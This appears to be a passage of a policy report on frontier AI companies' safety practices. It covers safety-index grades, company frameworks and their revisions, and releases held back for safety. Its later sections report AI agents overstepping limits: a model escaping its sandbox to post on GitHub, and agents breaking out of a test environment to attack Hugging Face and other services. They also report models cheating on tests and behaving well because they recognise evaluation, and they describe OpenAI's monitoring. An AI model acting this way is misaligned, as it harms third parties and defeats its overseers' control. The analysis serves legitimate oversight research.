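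The institute's staff gather evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. They use public documents and a 35-question survey of the companies, and for the latest edition they stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then grade the companies from A+ (4.3) to F (0), each in the domains they know best, and decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their grades within each domain, then averages the domain grades to get an overall grade. It doesn't publish the individual grades, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

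The table gives the overall grades from the last two editions and the grades for the two domains most closely related to release decisions. The last column shows which companies signed the Seoul commitments.

| Company | Overall, Winter 2025 | Overall, Summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Seoul signatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | Yes |
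| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C+ | C | Yes (as Google) |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- (0.88) | F | D- | Yes (as Zhipu.ai) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | F | D- | No |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D- | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F | F | Yes |

The risk assessment domain covers external evaluators. Its six indicators include whether outsiders got meaningful access to a model before release and whether independent experts checked the company's own safety tests. Reviewers grade the tests a company has carried out and give no credit for promised ones. OpenAI scored highest in this domain because it ran a broader set of tests and used a wider range of external testers, but its lead was narrow, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind got the same letter grade. For the latest edition, the institute also asked companies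 about their financial and governance ties to each evaluator, so that reviewers could judge how independent the testing was. But reviewers give one grade for the whole domain, so the index doesn't grade external testing separately.

Meta has improved the most since the index began. In the 2024 edition, which covered six companies, Meta failed and Anthropic came first with a C, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Meta rose to a D by Winter 2025 and to a D+ in the latest edition. The Future of Life Institute credits it with a more detailed safety framework and with paying outsiders to find flaws that could lead to catastrophic harm. xAI fell from a D to an F.

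Comparisons between editions need some care. The latest one added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and a new reviewer joined the panel. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C could partly reflect those changes. A company's grade could also fall without any change in its practices if it stops answering the survey, because reviewers then have less evidence. Cumming (2025) welcomed five leading companies taking part in the survey for the first time in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the institute's announcement of the Winter 2025 edition. Five of the nine companies answered the latest survey, but xAI, which had answered every earlier one since the first edition, did not.

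The grade for information sharing also includes indicators for answering the survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. The grade therefore partly reflects how far a company cooperates with the institute and whether it supports a policy that a company could reasonably reject while still testing its models well.

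Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index's framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral develops open models, which users can download and modify. The objection has some merit, because one indicator is whether a company prevents customers from removing safeguards by retraining a model, and that is much harder to prevent once customers have their own copy. But a company can still test open models before release and publish a safety framework. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said it had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without getting an answer.

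The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also can't always tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. The main exception is four safety benchmarks, developed by outside researchers, that measure how models behave. These can show that a released model is unsafe, but not whether anyone at the company argued for holding it back.

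A company can evidently rank at the top of the index while weakening the pledge that bears most directly on whether it releases a dangerous model. The reviewers found that the four highest-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic kept its overall C+ and got the best grade for its safety framework, even as the institute urged it to reverse the change. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the findings to mean that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a lasting alternative.

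### Documents that came late or never

Publication promises are the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether a document exists and when it appeared. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025. The AI Safety Index counts compliance with these commitments as one of ten indicators in its information-sharing domain. The Future of Life Institute also lists several independent trackers of companies' safety practices. SaferAI, a nonprofit, updated its ratings of published frameworks in July 2026, but the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman had last updated his tracker, AI Lab Watch, in September 2025.

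Two signatories still had not published a full framework in the summer of 2026. The institute reported that Z.ai had published none, and it was urging Mistral to publish a full one. It made the same recommendation to Alibaba and DeepSeek, but they had not signed at Seoul and so had not promised to publish a framework.

xAI did publish a framework, but late. In February 2025 it released a draft and promised a revised version within three months. The deadline passed in May, and the final version appeared on 20 August. In the meantime, on 9 July, xAI launched its model Grok 4 without a safety report. The model card, a shorter relative of the system card, came out on the same day as the framework, six weeks after the launch. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, had said in July that the company did test Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. If so, xAI failed to publish its tests on time but didn't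 skip them.

xAI's framework was late, and even now that it is finished, it may not have much influence on launches. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that the company had no procedure connecting a breach of its capability thresholds to a decision about deployment.

Google was late to report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, releasing the model on 25 March 2025 and publishing its model card about three weeks later, on 16 April. Google said that the first version was experimental and that documentation would follow when the model became generally available. But it had opened the experimental version to free users within days, so many people could use the model before they could read about its safety tests. Google had also promoted it as its most intelligent model, which makes it hard to argue that the launch was too minor to need a report.

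OpenAI did make an argument of that kind about GPT-4.1, which it launched on 14 April 2025 without a system card. It said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get a separate system card. Two days later it launched two more capable models, o3 and o4-mini, with a system card. Omitting the one for GPT-4.1 didn't break the July 2023 commitments as written, because they cover only models beyond the industry frontier. The White House's text for the September signatories was stricter on this point. It compared a new model with the company's own most advanced one, so a company couldn't avoid the commitments just because a rival was ahead.

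These cases are better evidence of companies' conduct than an average score, because the dates are public and hard for the companies to reinterpret. Google and xAI published their safety documents only after releasing the models, when the documents could no longer inform the decision to launch. This suggests that a promise to publish did not delay these launches. The companies may still have finished their tests on time and been late only in publishing the documents.

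### What companies would have done anyway

A score measures whether a company did something after it signed, and some of that would have happened without the pledge. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on their actions after signing, for instance six months later, partly to clarify whether the pledge changed what they did. No such reports accompanied the White House commitments, and the study has no scores from before July 2023 for comparison.

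OpenAI received a point for external red-teaming, but it was using outside red-teamers before it signed the pledge. It had recruited more than 50 experts from outside the company to test GPT-4 before that model's launch in March 2023. OpenAI launched its Red Teaming Network in September 2023, two months after signing, so the pledge may have made the arrangement more formal.

Market incentives can explain other points. For example, all 16 companies reported what their models can do, which a company that sells AI models has a commercial reason to do even without a promise to the White House.

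The companies that signed first also scored higher, with the July 2023 signatories averaging 69.0% and the September group 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments. Signing two months earlier is unlikely to explain the difference, since both groups had more than a year to publish evidence. The gap was wider for membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, whose six members averaged 74.4% while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The forum may have helped its members comply by publishing guidance on safety practices, but it also attracts companies that develop frontier models and already have large safety teams.

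Apple is a poor baseline for OpenAI or Google, because it is unusually secretive and had only just launched its main AI product. It signed a year after the first group and had done little by the cut-off date. Treating its 13.3% score as typical of a company without a pledge would imply that the commitments had a very large effect.

The AI Safety Index also allows a rough comparison between companies that signed at Seoul and companies that didn't. Alibaba never signed, but its overall score of 0.87 was higher than those of two signatories, xAI (0.65) and Mistral (0.33), and almost the same as that of a third, Z.ai (0.88). Alibaba and Z.ai, which are both Chinese, also got the same grades for risk assessment and safety frameworks. The comparison gives no evidence that signing made a difference among the weaker companies. However, two non-signatories are too few to establish that the pledge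 had no effect, and the Future of Life Institute attributes the ratings of both companies largely to Chinese regulation.

Publishing the scores could itself put pressure on companies. The Future of Life Institute intends its index to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards", which would give companies more reason to keep their pledges. Meta's rise from a failing grade may reflect that pressure, but Meta could also have improved for its own reasons. There is some evidence from an older index that scores technology companies on users' rights. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kogen, who interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups and concluded that the index gave social movements useful, newsworthy information. That is a plausible first step towards changing companies' behaviour, but it doesn't guarantee change.

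Even real improvements after a pledge can have another cause. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller safety frameworks in the period covered by the latest index, but the Future of Life Institute notes that legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union were approaching at the time. Those deadlines gave companies a reason to publish frameworks regardless of their voluntary commitments.

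## What company safety frameworks require before a release, and how they have been rewritten

A safety framework can change a release only if it contains a rule that stops or alters one and the company keeps that rule once it has a dangerous model. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. Another 11 companies had adopted similar ones by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. The three main frameworks are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

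### OpenAI's rule

The 15 April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. In each category, a model is rated High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology, for example, a High model gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, while a Critical model could let an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

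Before a launch, OpenAI staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and either judges whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for deeper testing. OpenAI may not launch a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development. In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet worked out those safeguards, and it promised to halt further development of any Critical model until it had.

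OpenAI's advisory group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, can accept whatever risk remains, and can act without the group. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board itself can reverse them. For major launches, OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for deploying, with redactions where it thinks necessary. It brings in outside testers if it decides a launch warrants them and suitable ones are available.

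Much therefore depends on what the chief executive considers sufficient. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch called the April 2025 text clearly better organised than its predecessor, but objected that OpenAI doesn't state how sure it must be that the safeguards work. It argued that without this, the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

### One model's path through the rule

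OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. In its system card, the company treated the model as High in cybersecurity, a first for any of its launches, and described the rating as a precaution.

A model reaches that threshold if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting software flaws that matter in practice. The advisory group doesn't need proof that a model can do either, because it may weigh all the evidence instead of relying on test scores. OpenAI also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out.

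Because of this rating, the framework required OpenAI to protect the model with stricter security and to have safeguards against misuse before releasing it to customers. The company can justify those safeguards by showing that the model won't help attackers, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it relied on a mixture of refusal training, automated monitoring and a trusted-access programme for security work.

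The framework also calls for safeguards against misalignment, in which a model causes harm on its own initiative, before a High cyber model is used at large scale inside the company. It is unclear whether this applies to every High cyber model. The list of required safeguards contains no exception, but the description of the risk refers to cyber ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. Because of this ambiguity, the company could decide after seeing a model that it doesn't need the safeguards if it lacks such autonomy.

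OpenAI still released GPT-5.3-Codex after giving it this rating. The rating is fairly good evidence that the framework influenced the safeguards, because OpenAI had published the requirement almost ten months earlier and could not have invented it afterwards to explain the launch. OpenAI might have added monitoring even without a framework, since a company selling a tool that could help people break into networks has legal and commercial reasons to watch how customers use it. An outsider would need to know the launch date OpenAI had planned before it rated the model to tell whether the safeguards delayed the launch.

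### Anthropic's rule

Anthropic used to have a similar rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 (version 2.2) allowed the company to deploy a model only if it was far enough below the capability thresholds or if the safeguards for the relevant threshold were in place. Anthropic grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, the highest it has put into practice, includes classifiers (separate AI models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), access controls and protection against theft of the model's weights.

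The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July 2026 separates what Anthropic will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of its four thresholds, two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one concerns automated research. For a model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections or better. For a model that could stand in for the world's few leading specialists and help design new weapons, it promises protections at least as strong, applied to more kinds of use. It recommends that the industry also secure such a model against well-funded teams, but it doesn't unconditionally promise to do so itself.

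Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment go ahead. They must explain why the benefits justify the risks. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, normally hear about the decision afterwards. Both must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the model's marginal risk being low because rivals' models pose the same danger anyway.

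Risk Reports appear every three to six months, so most launches don't have one of their own. If a new model is significantly more capable than those already analysed, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis of it. Anthropic must get an outside review if the trust requests one, or if the public version of a report on a model above the automated-research threshold leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. The reviewer receives the report up to a week after the board does and has 30 days to comment, by which time the chief executive may already have approved the launch. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve the choice of reviewer.

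A model crosses the automated-research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or if AI doubles the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power and efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold improvement. At double the pace, one year would bring two years of progress, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

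In July 2026 Anthropic added that the threshold isn't crossed if AI merely keeps progress steady. Suppose yearly improvement would have slowed from 9 times to 3 times without AI help, but AI tools keep it at 9. AI has then doubled the pace, since a ninefold gain equals two threefold gains in a row, yet the model remains below the threshold. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend isn't a sign that this has begun. The drawback is that much research could become automated before the strictest promises apply.

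### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In September 2025, it narrowed their definitions to the threats that need the strictest oversight and described a risk assessment that ends with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026, it added a category called Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. The company also applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, as part of normal development. This is sensible, but it makes the framework's influence harder to observe, because reaching a threshold may not visibly change anything.

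Meta's framework helped shape the criteria OpenAI uses to choose which dangers to track. But the Future of Life Institute found that Meta has weakened or dropped its pledge to pause. It also found that xAI has no procedure linking its thresholds to deployment, so those thresholds are unlikely to stop a launch.

### What happens when a rival goes first

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and conclude that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

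Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from earlier sections, adopts the same clause. Its filter stops 95% of attempts to misuse its model. A rival then releases an equally capable model whose filter stops 40%. Larkfield could argue that attackers will use the rival's model, so switching to a cheaper filter that stops 50% would add little risk. That may be true, but a third company could then make the same argument about both of them. Requiring Larkfield to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's limits how far they can fall, but it still ties the minimum standard to the least careful developer.

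Anthropic's first policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund trace how this exception widened. The second version, of October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Since February 2026, Anthropic has instead started from a more modest set of promises, and it adds stronger ones if its rivals also make them or if it has a clear lead.

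Anthropic used to need evidence about its competitors before it could relax its commitments. Under the new wording, its stronger promises apply only once it has such evidence. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information about competitors. Because companies keep much of their safety work private, the stronger promises will often not apply.

### The end of Anthropic's pause pledge

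Anthropic used to describe its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. It removed that wording in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company now writes of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both limited to models above the automated-research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay as needed to match them. In other cases, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing but does not commit to it.

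Anthropic's main stated reason is the race described earlier in this report. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". The company therefore dropped its pledge before the pledge was tested, so researchers have no pause to study.

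Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. A decision from that same month shows how much the policy left to judgement. Once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the old policy required an "affirmative case", a document explaining how the company had reduced the risks from a misaligned model. On 10 February Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like.

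Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one and dropped the promise of an affirmative case. A complete rewrite of the policy almost certainly took longer than two weeks to prepare, although the timing looks convenient. Anthropic had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which it had promised to do whether or not the model crossed the old threshold. But Anthropic still has a reason to avoid declaring the new threshold crossed, because the delay promises and the only automatic requirement for outside review now depend on it. The company has already revised the definition twice.

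Holden Karnofsky, who led work on version 3.0, defended the change partly by citing what the company had learned from earlier versions. Williams and Freund report that he stressed how much effort ASL-3 had taken, and said that the highest security level on a scale developed by RAND, a research organisation, isn't currently achievable. This supports writing policies early and revising them, because a company learns how much work its safeguards take by trying to build them, and some of its first promises will turn out to be impossible. Anthropic says its earlier policy worked as a "forcing function" that got difficult safety work done on time. If so, an early policy can improve a release even if the company later withdraws parts of it, but the evidence so far is Anthropic's own account.

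Critics reply that a policy that changes whenever it becomes hard to follow doesn't commit the company to much. Williams and Freund worry that a report of high risk will cause less alarm than a pause would have, and that other companies will weaken their promises without adding the new transparency measures. They also note that Anthropic could have made promises that are easy to keep and don't depend on rivals, such as requiring the board to approve any model above a certain capability. People who had taken the pause pledge as binding felt misled, and some dispute that it had always been conditional.

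Williams and Freund still came to view the update more favourably than they first had, because they had doubted that Anthropic would pause and they prefer an honest policy to a promise nobody will keep. This is a fair defence of the update, but in making it they concede that a voluntary pledge to stop probably wouldn't have survived strong competition, as the race models predict.

### Smaller revisions and OpenAI's rewrite

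Some of Anthropic's earlier policy changes also came around the time the rule in question applied. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had completed a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. In the same update it extended the interval to six months, saying that the deadline had encouraged rushed testing. On 14 May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees trying to steal a model, from the threats that ASL-3 security must withstand. It said the main danger was large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, which doesn't require stealing the model. Eight days after that change, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3. Both explanations are reasonable, but in each case the company judged its own rule too strict at a time when relaxing it was useful.

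Not every revision loosened the rules. In April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request outside reviews. The reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. According to Williams and Freund, version 3.0 did not lower any existing safeguard.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision was also mixed. It added AI self-improvement as a separate category and paid more attention to misaligned models inside the company, but it removed persuasion (Goldman and Kahn 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). The first version had rated a model Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI said persuasion didn't meet its new definition of severe harm and needed solutions across society. It said it would handle the risk through its usage rules. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the need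 for a wider response "does not get OpenAI off the hook".

OpenAI began a bigger rewrite of its safety framework in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. By then the company was also dealing with its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds mostly written in 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

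OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model was rated Critical, but it didn't. *Path to Astra*, the OpenAI post that gave the model that rating on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 version.

The company's later posts move the safety decision to an earlier stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a type of training in which a model learns from rewards. It says OpenAI is working on a framework to make this standard practice. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for research and internal use as well as public release. This makes sense because the model that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, so a rule that applied only at launch would have come too late.

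OpenAI and Anthropic now keep separate documents for their legal duties. OpenAI (2026) published one in May for Californian and European rules, and Anthropic has a similar one. Keeping them separate makes it easier for a company to change a voluntary promise without changing what it tells regulators.

### What declared crossings have changed

The table lists the main cases since May 2025 in which Anthropic or OpenAI publicly treated a model as having reached a new level. It leaves out later models with the same rating as an earlier one. The first three entries come from the companies' launch documents, and the last comes from CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

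| Date | Model | Level | Safeguards | Audience or timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3, weapons risks (precaution) | Classifiers against weapons requests; tighter security for weights | No restriction or delay attributed to the rating |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High, biology and chemistry (precaution) | Stronger protection against biological misuse | No restriction or delay attributed to the rating |
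| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cybersecurity (precaution) | Refusal training and monitoring | Trusted access for some security work |
| September 2026 | Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Stronger safeguards, including during development | Internal work paused in August |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | Critical, cybersecurity | Use limited to authorised security work | Selected vetted customers first |

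When a model crosses a threshold, companies have usually added safeguards and gone ahead with the launch. They restrict who gets a model more often in cybersecurity, where the same skills help attackers and defenders, so a company can keep selling to customers it trusts. In the first three cases, the companies acted before they were sure that the model had reached the threshold. This counts against the simplest version of the bad-incentive argument, because they could have disputed the crossings they declared. But their safeguards were ready, so declaring a crossing didn't force them to halt.

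OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, rated Critical, to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its programme for authorised security work. On the same day, it opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber, rated High, to every customer in the programme. The Critical rating may explain the difference, but companies often release new models to a small group first, and OpenAI planned to extend GPT-6 Cyber to the remaining customers within weeks.

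Astra is the main exception to the pattern, because OpenAI halted work on it while a Critical rating was possible. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI paused internal work on the model on 7 August until it met stricter security controls. This broadly matches the framework's instruction to stop developing a Critical model until the company has specified suitable safeguards. However, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both Astra's test results and the Hugging Face attack as reasons for tightening its safeguards, so the pause can't be attributed to the framework alone. OpenAI could also end the halt by writing the missing standards and judging for itself that Astra met them.

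## Releases that were delayed, restricted or withheld, and the stated reasons

OpenAI's pause on Astra is one of the few cases where a developer publicly held back a model and cited safety as the reason. In these cases, outsiders can usually confirm what the company did but can rarely confirm its reasons.

### Cautious launches from GPT-2 to Muse

The best-known early case is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company published a small version and held back the largest, saying people could use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

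Public release dates confirm that OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2. It did so on its own judgement, years before the White House commitments. Critics suspected a publicity stunt, and OpenAI gave up little by waiting because it wasn't selling the model. The delay may also have achieved little, since two computer science graduates published their own replica of the full model in August 2019.

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model, a type that anyone can download. Sam Altman wrote that the company had planned to launch it the following week but needed "time to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas", according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025). Extra tests make particular sense for an open-weight model, because a company can't withdraw it once people have copies. Altman also gave the planned launch date,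 which is unusual and lets outsiders measure the delay. But OpenAI had already postponed the model once that summer, so the project may simply have been running late.

In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Anthropic said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that defenders needed a head start on attackers.

Anthropic's motive is harder to confirm. Large models are expensive to run, and a company short of chips might start with a few big customers even without safety concerns. The choice of partners doesn't settle the question, because technology firms and banks have a lot of software to defend but can also pay high prices. The restriction was also good publicity, since it let Anthropic present Mythos as too powerful to sell openly. Safety may still have been the main reason for the restriction.

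The evidence is weakest for Meta's delay of Muse because it rests on Mark Zuckerberg's word. He mentioned the delay while arguing against a coordinated slowdown, which gave him a reason to present the delay as a safety measure. Meta was catching up with the leading developers at the time, so it may have needed those months to make Muse competitive.

### Models that misbehaved before release

In these early cases, companies mostly worried that people might misuse a model. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was also holding models back because of actions the models took without being asked.

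One OpenAI model was trained to work alone for long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI let some of its staff use it under monitoring, according to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. In one case, it was told to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging system. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in, and then posted the results on the public website GitHub.

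OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour, so the company paused internal access to the model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole task instead of judging each action separately. Staff then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. The company restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

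The GitHub post proposed an improvement in a public contest to train a small language model quickly. Other participants saw the post before OpenAI closed it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. Those entries support OpenAI's account of what the model did, but they can't confirm the pause or the reason for it. OpenAI would also have had a commercial reason to fix the model before selling it.

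A more serious incident became public in July. While OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of unreleased models, its AI agents broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. The agents also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). METR later investigated the agents' behaviour. By late October, OpenAI had reviewed its models' activity more widely and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

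Astra was not involved in the attack. OpenAI also believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, the incident is better evidence of danger from unfinished models inside a company than from models already on sale.

OpenAI responded first by restricting its own research. It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each piece of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Fortune reported that work on customer-facing products continued.

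The company then expanded its monitoring. OpenAI's August post describes the new system, in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. For each of the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and they are expected to pause the work if they can't. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and said its tighter security had brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research.

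If those figures are right, publicity alone is a poor explanation for the changes, and self-protection is a better one. A company whose agents have broken into other firms' systems could face lawsuits and investigations, and it has to regain control of its own network regardless of what it has promised about safety.

Anthropic's models had also accessed other organisations' systems during tests. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Pausing training can delay a later model, but outsiders would need the company's internal schedule to know by how much. A training pause is therefore weaker evidence of a changed release than a cancelled launch date.

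### Astra's delay and restricted launch

Astra is the best-documented case of a capability rating affecting a release. On the night of 6 August, after expert assessments and several days of internal evaluations, OpenAI concluded that the model might be Critical. It announced the pause the next day. By 18 August, some of Astra's training and testing met the stricter security requirements, but a significant number of other projects were still on hold.

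OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and launched the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The evidence for the rating included more than standard tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it found new ways to break into a well-protected browser and operating system.

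The rating still depends on OpenAI's own definition and assessment. Some outside evidence supports it, but only for a related model, GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released in November. OpenAI's researchers used that model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, classified them as high severity and began releasing fixes, according to CNA. The danger OpenAI described was therefore probably real, but the evidence doesn't show how much that danger affected the launch date.

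OpenAI said it had "delayed parts of Astra's development and release" while it strengthened and tested its safeguards, but it didn't say how long the release was delayed. The company launched Astra 27 days after first announcing that Astra might be Critical, so the announcement can't have delayed the launch by more than that. Ordinary launch work may have taken up some of those days, and the pause after the Hugging Face incident could have delayed the launch before the announcement.

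The restrictions are easier to confirm. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that Astra went first to a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak access programme, with ChatGPT's paying customers and software developers due to follow "in the coming days". A rollout over a few days could equally be meant to spread the load on OpenAI's computers. The limits on cyber functions are more clearly about safety. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*, customers could use the model to review and repair code, but it refused to write sample attacks that demonstrate a flaw. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work.

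OpenAI acknowledged that these limits would block some legitimate work by people defending their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It also warned that its monitoring might interrupt work unrelated to security, particularly when an agent runs for a long time. A company seeking only publicity could have announced a Critical rating without making its product less convenient to use.

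OpenAI also reported large improvements in the model. On tests in which people try to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test copied the conditions of the Hugging Face incident by giving the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol, without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. These results suggest that the extra work made a difference, but Astra could also have behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as "highly evaluation aware".

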